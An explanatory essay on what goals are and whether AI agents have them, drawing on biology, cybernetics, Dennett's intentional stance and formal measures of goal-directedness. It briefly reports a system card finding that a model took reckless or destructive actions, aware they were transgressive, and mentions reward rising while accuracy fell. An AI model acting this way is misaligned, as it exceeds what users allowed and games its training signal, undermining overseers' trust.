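# Where goals come from, and whether AI systems have them

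## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI wants something

People commonly say "the AI wants to finish the task" when software keeps working on a problem after its first attempts fail. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this can be literally true. Much of the disagreement is older than AI and concerns what a goal is, whether in an animal, a thermostat or a computer. Broadly, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed toward. A want, or desire, is a narrower kind of goal, one that exists as a state of the system itself and moves it to act.

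Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a program that can use tools such as a command line, as well as produce text) to repair some software until all its tests pass. The agent edits a file, runs the tests, and keeps editing until they all pass, then stops. Someone who says that the agent wanted to finish may only be describing how it behaves, in that it tries another route when one is blocked. Or they may mean that something in the network's internal activity represents the finished task and guides each step. They could also be referring to the agent's history, because its developers trained the network on many tasks of this kind and training strengthened whatever led to finished ones. And some people will take the remark to mean that the agent feels an urge, like a person who can't leave a crossword alone.

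Evidence for one of these readings need not be evidence for another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal square on a grid with obstacles. An agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill, so behaviour alone can mislead. The researchers therefore changed the grids in controlled ways and used probes, which test whether information about the goal can be read from the network's internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. Neither method gives evidence about whether the agent felt anything.

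Developers also mix these readings in their own descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos 5 reports occasional "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", which describes behaviour and assigns the goal to the user. It also reports that analyses of the network's internals indicated an awareness that the actions were transgressive, which is a claim about an inner state. Whether the model itself wanted anything remains open. An employee who cuts corners for a client may care about the client's result or only about finishing the job, and her behaviour looks the same either way.

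### What a goal is and how it got there

Nobody doubts that hunger is a want, and we can ask two questions about it. The first is what makes it a want for food. Perhaps it is that hunger sends the animal looking for food and lets up once the animal has eaten. The second is how animals came to have it. Animals without hunger tended to starve and leave few descendants. We can likewise ask what, if anything, makes finishing the task the AI agent's goal, and what process gave it that goal. People who say that a machine's wants come from its computation are often answering the first question while people who say that wants come from selection are answering the second, so they can argue for a long time even when their views are compatible.

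Biologists have had this argument. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and called them equally legitimate. Warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter. They have evolved a genetic makeup that makes them respond to the right signals, and the screech owl nesting next door has not. The days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to leave. Finally, a cold air mass passed over that day.

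Mayr called the short days and the cold, acting on the bird's physiology, the *proximate* causes of the flight. The winter food shortage and the inherited disposition were the *ultimate* causes, which natural selection had built into the species over thousands of generations. A complete explanation needs both. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. For example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that thyroid gland in the diet makes legs grow at any age, even in a tadpole far too young to leave the water, but his finding is compatible with their explanation.

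An AI agent's decision can have both a proximate and an ultimate explanation. When an agent decides to run the tests again, the proximate cause is the computation in the network that produced the decision. The ultimate cause is that training strengthened such computations because they led to passing tests. Identifying one cause does not refute the other.

Mayr's distinction separates kinds of causes, but it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about which of them, if any, a want *consists* in. A jug's history explains how it came to hold water, but an exact copy that came about by accident would hold water just as well. An exact copy of a banknote, however, is a forgery because of where it came from. Some philosophers think a system's history doesn't affect whether it has wants, just as it doesn't affect whether a jug holds water. Others think it does, as it affects whether a banknote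 is real.

The two kinds of cause are also harder to separate than the warbler example suggests. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) accept that answers to "how" and "why" questions complement each other, but they point out that a migrating bird doesn't alter the seasons it responds to. Many organisms, however, do alter the conditions that select them. Peahens' preferences shape the peacock's tail while the available tails shape the preferences, and earthworms change the soil, which then exerts selection on earthworms. Some AI training has a similar loop because it selects among the network's own attempts, so an approach the network never tries can't be rewarded.

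A further question is how anyone could tell whether an AI wants something. Mayr held that a goal-directed process is one controlled by an internal program. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that observers cannot see the program, so they judge by behaviour instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that this confuses what makes something a goal with how we find out about it. The reply seems right, and it matters for AI. People usually judge what an agent wants by its behaviour, but this doesn't show that wanting consists only of behaviour. Access to every number inside the network would not help much either, without some view about which inner states count as wants.

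### Five cases

Physics explains why a rock rolling downhill reliably ends up at the bottom, and hardly anyone would call the bottom its goal. Okasha makes the same point with a marble coming to rest in a bowl, and notes that behavioural definitions of goal-directedness have had trouble excluding the marble.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. Unlike a rock, it corrects for disturbances (engineers call this feedback), but a person chose the setting.

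Some bacteria swim toward water with more oxygen, though nobody chose a setting for them. Okasha reports that Mayr counted this movement as goal-directed. Such a bacterium descends from others whose similar movements helped them survive, and it spends much of its energy maintaining its own cell.

A chess program searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest estimated chance of winning. In some sense it plans, and it does so better than any human player. But it deals only with positions on a chessboard, and losing a game does it no harm.

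The last case is a language model working as an agent, which takes its task from an instruction in ordinary words. The task can be long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a 30-hour formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the proof so that a computer can check every step. The next user may ask the same network for a holiday plan. This case is so hard to classify partly because the target changes with every request.

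An account of goals has to address all five, and one that attributes goals to the language model may have to attribute them to the thermostat too. Perhaps the cases people call goal-directed have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke. Okasha takes this possibility seriously, citing psychological studies suggesting that people are disposed from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

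### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. It takes in the text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words.

Developers begin with *pretraining*. The training program shows the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The penalty is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. It is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The average penalty, which training tries to reduce, is the *training objective* at this stage. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the scale at trillions of tokens and hundreds of days of computing. The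 resulting network can continue a recipe, a court ruling or a quarrel between two people, but it has no settled character of its own.

The developers then tune it into an assistant. They train it to imitate examples of good answers, and then often train it further using people's preferences. In the standard method described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that score well. Anthropic says it aimed to make Mythos 5 an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

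That last kind of training is *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when they led to a higher *reward*, a numerical score for an attempt. The *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the weights produce. The training objective is now the policy's average reward.

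When a program can check the results of a task, for example by running a software test or matching an exact answer, developers can train a model without human judges. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this with preference tuning, which teaches taste using a learned judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls training with program checks the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

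One common method, group relative policy optimization, works roughly by comparing a network's attempts at the same task. The network might make eight attempts at one programming task. If three pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and five fail and get 0, the average is 0.375. Each passing attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.375 below it. The training program adjusts the weights to make the steps of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the network learns nothing from the task. No one writes down a goal for the network to hold at any point in this procedure.

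When people use the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed and it receives no reward. The agent that repairs software can still react to a failed test, because the failure appears in the text it is processing. Any goal it has while working must therefore lie in the combination of its fixed weights, that text, and the network's current activity. Developers constantly revise their methods, but this outline has been stable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training summary for Anthropic's November models and earlier ones.

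Reward is a number that the training program uses to change a network's weights. It can change the network without the network having any representation of it, so training on reward doesn't show that the network wants reward. Reward can also differ from what the developers intended. In one of Verma's training runs, for example, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The *learned goal*, if a trained network has one, may differ from both the reward and the developers' intention.

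### Teleology and teleonomy

The worry that an AI's purposes are really its maker's has an ancient form. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman imposes order on the world from outside to make it as good as possible. Aristotle placed purposes inside living things, and thought an animal has its parts because it needs them for its own way of life. He called the purpose for which something happens its final cause. *Teleology* is the later word for explanation by purposes.

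By the middle of the twentieth century many biologists distrusted the word. It recalled theories of a special life force, and it seemed to let a future outcome cause a present event. Some would write that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, to avoid writing that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh offered the adjective "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems. In the passage that Hennig quotes, the point was to describe end-directedness without "a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle", that is, without supposing that the end itself does the pushing. (Aristotle probably never supposed this.)

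Mayr narrowed *teleonomy* to systems that operate on a program, including computers. He considered a bird acting on its genetic code exactly as purposive as a computer programmed to respond to its inputs, but he saw no purpose in the evolution that produced the bird. Okasha doubts the idea of a genetic program, since genes respond so heavily to their surroundings, and thinks an inner representation of the goal is a more promising common feature. A language model also fits Mayr's definition awkwardly, because people wrote the code that trains and runs it but not the weights that hold its dispositions.

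### Five accounts of goals and five possible sources

Current accounts of goals differ over what "directed" requires. On one account, a system has a goal if it steers toward an outcome and corrects its course after disturbances. On another, it has a goal if treating it as though it had one is the best way to predict its behaviour. On a historical account, its goals are the outcomes for which selection, which may include learning, preserved its behaviour. A more demanding view reserves goals of a system's own for things that, like organisms, must continually rebuild themselves to keep existing. On a fifth view, a want is an inner state that moves the system to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many versions of this view would allow language agents to have desires, though some philosophers would add that the state must involve feeling.

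Where goals come from is a separate question, and a single system could get them from more than one source. Evolution gave animals drives, which are persistent wants such as hunger that operate across many situations, and some people doubt that anything else could produce them. Training might build goals into a network by strengthening whatever computations led to success. Goals might also emerge as systems become more capable, if a system good enough at solving problems comes to pursue the means that most goals require. A network might acquire goals through imitation, since learning from human writing teaches it to produce characters who want things. Competition between AI systems might favour those that act to keep themselves running or to get themselves copied, whether or not anyone intended them to.

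## Goals as steering toward a target

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it had to predict from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The short paper applied the same account of purpose to machines and animals, and it helped found cybernetics, the study of control in both.

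"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses machines to explain goals. A clock's maker has a purpose, but the clock's hands don't move toward any final condition. Anyone can fire a gun at random, so reaching a target isn't part of how a gun works. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is different, because signals from the ship keep correcting its course. This is *negative feedback*: the gap between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour, and the correction acts to reduce the gap. Because the gap exists at each moment, no future event has to cause the behaviour.

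Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, but in the same paper they classed some behaviour without it as purposeful, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick for any signal to correct. Perhaps they meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog before the strike but not during it.

### A thermostat and a ball

Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 degrees, the room is at 16, and the heating halves the error, initially 4 degrees, at each step. (Most household thermostats only switch on and off, but halving keeps the arithmetic simple.) The room warms to 18, 19 and 19.5 degrees as the error falls to 2, 1 and 0.5. If someone then opens a window and the room drops to 17, the error jumps to 3 and falls again to 1.5 and 0.75, without the thermostat needing any information about the window.

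More generally, if each step subtracts *k* times the error *e*, the next error is (1 − *k*) × *e*. When *k* is one half, the error shrinks smoothly. When *k* is 2.5 and the room can be cooled as well as heated, the error runs 4, −6, 9, −13.5, so the room swings from 16 degrees to 26, then 11, then 33.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-chasing machine that overshoots in this way. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. A system can therefore use feedback to steer toward a target without ever reaching it.

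A ball starts 4 centimetres from the lowest point of a rounded bowl of thick syrup. The sides are steeper farther out, so the ball moves faster there, and its distance from the bottom halves in equal intervals, from 4 centimetres to 2, then 1, then 0.5. If someone pushes it aside, it comes back. The same equation describes the ball and the thermostat, so the numbers alone are no reason to credit only one of them with a goal.

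Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purpose only in *active* behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the ball, whose energy came from whoever lifted it up the side. But it also excludes a soaring bird, which they classed as passive because the energy stays in the air, even though a soaring hawk can surely be looking for a meal.

Internal organisation seems a better guide to whether a system has a goal. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), a framework for comparing very different kinds of minds, describes goal pursuit as needing distinct mechanisms that measure a state, store a set value and act to reduce the difference between the two. The ball has no such parts. They can be very crude, though. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a thermostat made from two strips of different metals, which bend as they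 warm and trip a switch. Nothing in it represents the temperature as a number, and the set value is the position of the switch. Moving the switch makes the same device hold a different temperature, whereas changing where the ball ends up requires reshaping or tilting the bowl, which is also what pushes the ball there.

### Persistence, plasticity and basins of attraction

After the Second World War, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness more exactly. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) states the two tests that came out of this work. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, within some range of disturbances, it adjusts to keep moving toward the outcome. A hunting falcon passes both tests because it can reach its prey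 from different starting points and adjusts its flight when the prey runs.

A marble in a bowl also returns to its resting place after being disturbed. Nagel tried to exclude it from goal-directed systems by requiring that the disturbing and restoring forces be independent except where the system's own organisation links them. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms regulate the engine's speed. When the governor is disconnected, any speed is compatible with any position of the arms. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, replies that the same is true of the marble, since shattering the bowl also breaks the link between disturbance and restoration. Requiring greater complexity doesn't solve the problem either, because a steel pendulum above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, gravity and magnetism, yet is no more goal-directed than an ordinary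 pendulum.

Bedau says the account fails because it tries to define goals without any notion of value. But if the marble has no goal because it gains nothing from reaching the bottom, then a thermostat has no goal either, since it gains nothing from a warm room. Requiring a benefit would therefore exclude the machines that inspired the account.

Other definitions include the marble. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after similar tampering.

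The definition does exclude some things. If you move one of the billiard balls rolling around a table, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite nudged out of its orbit has no tendency to return. A bottle cap keeps water in, but a molecule that gets outside doesn't come back.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, though weakly. Flint imagines adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts up a barrier, the robot lifts the ball over it, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. He sees this as a difference of degree. He also measures *retargetability*, which is how small a change would give the system a different target. A tiny change in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, but no comparably small change would redirect a ball without the robot. Flint doesn't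 require retargetability for something to be an optimizing system, but it distinguishes the thermostat from the ball better than robustness does.

The AI agent that repairs software until its tests pass does very well on these measures. It can start from many different bugs, and if a colleague deletes a file, it can write the file again. Changing a few words in the instruction gives it a different target. The number of failing tests works as an error signal, although it can rise for a while when one repair breaks something else. (The AI researcher Nate Soares uses "wanting" in roughly this behavioural sense when he links it to success at long tasks.) The agent is also fragile in the way Flint describes for robots, because it can recover from damage to the files it is working on but not from having its weights scrambled.

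### McShea's fields

Flint's definition describes a system that comes back after a disturbance, but doesn't explain what brings it back. In *Machine wanting*, the biologist Daniel McShea (2013) argues that all goal-directed systems consist of a small entity that moves inside a larger structure, which he calls a field, and that the field directs the entity. *Teleology*, a summary of his work, uses the homing torpedo again. The sound of the ship fills the surrounding water, so wherever the torpedo strays, the sound can turn it back. This accounts for both persistence and plasticity. The torpedo must also be partly free of the field's direction, or it would never stray and need correcting.

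McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, compare two watches. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays wrong until its owner resets it. A modern watch corrects itself using signals from a phone. The crucial difference is the external signal, since the mechanism inside the watch can't determine the right time alone.

McShea suggests that a want is a field of this kind in the brain. For example, someone sets out to post a letter, stops to pick up the newspaper, takes a phone call, meets a closed road and still reaches the post office. On his account, the want surrounds the person's thoughts and movements along the way and keeps drawing them back. McShea and Babcock call this idea speculative and say it so far has no positive support from neurobiology.

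McShea's claim about logic comes from David Hume. If it is raining and I have no shelter, it follows that I will get wet, but not that I will mind. McShea imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging. It can infer that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it does nothing, because inference alone can't make it care. He concludes that a machine running on pure logic will never want anything.

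This seems right as a point about inference, but it tells us less about actual computers, which are physical devices whose states cause other states. A thermostat switches the heating on without deducing that it should, and a language model produces probabilities shaped by training rather than deriving theorems from facts. McShea allows that the containment could in principle be virtual, so that ordinary computers might simulate behaviour driven by wants, but he suspects that physical containment works better and may need new hardware.

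The instruction is the nearest thing to a field in the software agent. It normally stays in the text that the network processes at every step, while edits and test results accumulate around it. Much like the person with the letter, the agent may spend an hour tracking down a missing library and then return to the failing tests. If this comparison is right, removing the instruction halfway through should make the agent stray from its task, unless something else, such as its notes, preserves the target.

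But an instruction of twenty words among many thousands is "larger" only in that it lasts and affects every step. McShea and Babcock insist that in brains they mean containment literally and physically. The agent has no such physical containment, yet it still returns to its course after deviating. This suggests that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require physical containment, though wanting might.

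### Goals never reached, and too many goals

Feedback requires a signal from the target, but sometimes the target doesn't exist. Okasha gives the example of a salmon returning to a home stream that has dried up. Similarly, an agent might work for hours to satisfy two tests that contradict each other. The salmon and the agent each seem to have a goal that they will never reach.

An obvious repair is to identify a system's goal by what it would have done, but this can fail. Tugby examines the idea using the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. On this view, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse because it would have caught one had one appeared. But suppose that its owner would have put down some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would have turned to the salmon. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for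 one. Adding "unless something interferes" doesn't help if interference just means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse.

Tugby explores treating goal-directedness as a real property that explains such hypothetical behaviour, as a glass's fragility explains why it would break if dropped. This avoids the counterexamples, but it means giving up the original hope of explaining purpose in terms of something simpler. An inner representation of the target, which Okasha favours, would also account for the salmon, because the representation can exist when the stream does not. Tugby worries that simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have representations.

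Another difficulty is that the cat's crouching fits more than one target, since the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream. An agent's work may likewise fit both "make the tests pass" and "make the software work". These targets can lead to different behavior when a test is wrong, because an agent aiming only to pass the tests has no reason to object to it. Experiments can distinguish between such targets. Okasha recounts the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day, which keeps the light around them fairly constant and, according to Wright, their oxygen supply too. Tests with artificial lamps can show that the plankton follow the light.

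Defining goals this way also risks finding them everywhere. The wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that someone could call whatever a system ends up doing its target. Flint requires the target to stay the same when the system is disturbed, which excludes the billiard balls but not the marble. McShea and Babcock accept the marble, and hurricanes as well, and reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees. They count how many levels of structure are nested inside one another and how many such systems operate in parallel. The marble has one level, while a dung beetle, which uses the light of the Milky Way to keep to a straight line, has many. This position is consistent, but it means that calling something "goal-directed" doesn't establish that it wants anything.

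Whether a system has a goal may depend partly on the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that measures of goal-directedness in AI indicate only how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be considered objective. Bedau rejects the related idea that people's interest in a system's end state determines whether it has a goal. Undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and a marble would have one if someone cared where it ended up. His objection is weaker against judging goals by model fit, since a model can fit an organism that no one has seen. That approach is close to the predictive account of goals, which philosophers call the intentional stance.

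### Testing for a stored goal

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, takes a different approach to the marble. The paper places simple physical systems, organisms and language models on one continuum, and proposes testing, by intervening on a system, whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one. It links this question to safety because the answer affects when it is reasonable to call an AI system an agent and who should be responsible for what it does.

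Intervening on a thermostat can reveal more than watching it. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 22 and changes nothing else, the room settles at 22. If someone holds a candle to the sensor, the heating goes off even though the room is cold. These two changes locate the stored target and the measurement. The marble has no equivalent of the dial.

Rewriting a language model's instruction is easy but shows only that the target depends on the text. A more informative experiment would leave the text alone and change the internal activity that appears to represent the goal. Probes like those in the earlier grid experiment can't show whether that activity steers the agent, because a network can carry information it never uses. If changing the activity sent the agent to a different square, around new obstacles and from several starting points, that would be good evidence that the stored information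 was steering it. A thermostat passes the same kind of test when someone turns its dial, so anyone who thinks that having a stored target is enough for wanting something must accept that the thermostat wants something too.

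## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as rationally pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour better than simpler descriptions do, even if the system doesn't store a target anywhere. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. You work out what the system ought to believe, given what it can observe, and what it ought to want. Then you predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

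Dennett compared this with two other ways of predicting. From the *physical stance*, you predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the *design stance*, you assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adapts three examples from Dennett that show when the intentional stance helps. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It contains a network that can pick strong moves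 without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. From those words, an ordinary player can predict that AlphaGo will win, but only someone very good at Go could predict its next move.

### Why Dennett thought the patterns were real

Dennett argued that goals are more than a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do by tracking their particles, but who have never thought of people as wanting anything. When a woman on the phone asks her husband to pick up some wine on the way home, anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside with a man and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but they can't understand how the eavesdropper did it with so little information, because they have missed a regularity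 in human behaviour.

In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett made the idea more exact. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places. Listing the string takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the ten exceptions takes little more than 100, since about ten bits are enough to locate each exception. The pattern is therefore real despite the exceptions. In the same way, a person can have a goal even if they sometimes fail to act on it.

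Dennett did leave the choice of pattern to the observer. One person may prefer a simple description with many exceptions and another a longer one with few, and he thought there might be no further fact about which is correct. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises the stance as roughly the claim that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. That is a fair summary of this part of his view, but it leaves out his claim that the pattern exists even if the Martians ignore it.

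### Goal-seeker or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two hypotheses about its path. Under the "device" hypothesis, the triangle only reacts to what is in front of it (six possibilities) and its last move (four). This makes 24 situations with four available moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible sets of reactions. Under the "agent" hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the best route, with some rate of error.

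We first calculate *D*, the probability of the observed moves under the device hypothesis, averaged over the device's possible reactions. We then calculate *A*, the corresponding probability under the agent hypothesis, averaged over the balloons and error rates. Bayes' rule specifies how evidence should change the odds between hypotheses. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the triangle is an agent is *A* / (*A* + *D*).

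The table gives −ln(*D*) and −ln(*A*), the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
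| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of about 6.85 makes the agent hypothesis about 940 times as probable as its rival. For the roundabout path, the ratio is nearly 100,000 to one in favour of the agent hypothesis. That balloon was hard to reach, so simple reactions were unlikely to produce even a clumsy route to it.

The fourth result depends on which kinds of agent the hypothesis includes. The figure of 30.3 is for agents that can change their goal partway. If an agent has to keep one goal throughout, the figure rises to 92.1, and the device hypothesis does better. Someone who walks toward the kitchen and then turns back to answer the door would look like a mechanism to an observer who assumed that people never change goals.

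For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But assigning a probability of one quarter to every move would give a penalty of 138.6, which is lower than either hypothesis's. The 92% therefore means only that the device hypothesis predicted the path less badly than the other one.

In their general version, Orseau and colleagues give longer descriptions a lower starting probability. This creates a problem, because a description of a device can include a planning program and a goal for it to plan with. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding only the length of the planning program, so the evidence can never favour "agent" by more than a fixed amount. The problem shrinks if the observer also takes into account the time needed to compute a prediction. This fits the story of the Martians, who can predict behaviour without referring to goals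 because they have unlimited computation.

The grid worlds were very small, as Xu and Rivera point out. It also isn't obvious what list of "devices" would be a fair rival for a language model. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether observers can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. It treats the stance as optional and allows many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

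### Counting bits above chance

A second approach asks whether a goal predicts behaviour better than chance does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse that smells cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The paper starts from a *utility function*, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Here, getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1.

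They then turn the goal into predictions without assuming that the mouse pursues it perfectly. If *U*(*a*) is the expected utility of an action *a*, the predicted probability of that action is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*a*)), where *β* stands for competence. When *β* is zero, the predicted mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows, it goes for the cheese more reliably. Each value of *β* gives the most random behaviour that achieves a certain average success, so the researchers assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and level of skill. They pick the *β* that best fits the mouse's actual moves and measure how much better its predictions are than guessing.

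Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time. The best *β* is about 1.1, which gives a predicted probability of 0.9 for the better move. A coin toss would give it 0.5. When the mouse gets it right, the goal-based prediction gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, where one bit is the information in a single fair coin toss. When the mouse gets it wrong, the prediction loses about 2.32 bits, because it had called that move unlikely. The average gain is

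0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits per choice.

A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that never fails scores a full bit. If the mouse chooses at random, the best *β* is zero and so is the score. A mouse that gets the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because *β* can be negative. Avoiding the cheese that reliably is as unlikely to be an accident as getting it that reliably. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

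A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating can score a full bit, the same as the perfect mouse, because the measure compares the goal with a coin toss, which any reliable mechanism beats. Dennett required the goal to predict behaviour better than simpler descriptions do, and a simple rule about temperature might predict the thermostat just as well. The measure therefore captures only part of his idea, and the comparison between agents and devices captures the rest.

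When a system's goal is unknown, the researchers search through many utility functions and take the highest score. This can go wrong because any system with fixed behaviour is perfectly directed toward doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, they score the system on what happens in its surroundings, not on its own actions. They say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

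One experiment used policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region on a grid, and made the region larger. The score for the official goal fell, because a larger region is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score from the search stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest squares of the region, and a goal consisting of just those squares predicted their behaviour better. A system's behaviour can therefore suggest a narrower goal than the one its reward specified.

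MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high on this measure for the intermediate outcome as for the later one. For example, an agent that can affect next year's research only through this year's budget would look at least as interested in the budget as in the research. Someone who watched only its spending could not tell whether money was its final goal or an instrumental one.

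Two policies that differ only in their first move may also end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that the measure gives unintuitive results in some cases and can't be computed in others. The scores' dependence on circumstances is probably the most serious weakness for AI safety, where the main worry is what a system will do in situations it hasn't met before.

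### Goals and mistakes

A mouse that gets the cheese nine times out of ten seems to want cheese and to make a mistake one time in ten. But it could also want to avoid cheese and usually fail. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this implausible explanation is hard to rule out.

A person can be modelled as a reward function *R*, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any *R*, some planner produces that behaviour from that *R*. For example, one planner ignores *R* and outputs the behaviour directly. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every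 situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, is not enough to identify a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding a few lines to the shortest program for the behaviour is enough to say "this person wants nothing and just acts like this", or "this person wants to act in exactly this way and succeeds". Both explanations are useless, but they are almost as simple as any explanation can be.

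The opposite goal is no easier to exclude. If you flip the sign of every number in the reward function and reverse the planner, so that it picks the worst action by the new numbers, the behaviour stays the same. A program that picks the action with the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the action with the highest. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

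Armstrong and Mindermann proved these points but only conjectured that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the useless ones. They argue that human bias takes a lot of information to describe. For example, experimenters found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include the size of the effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

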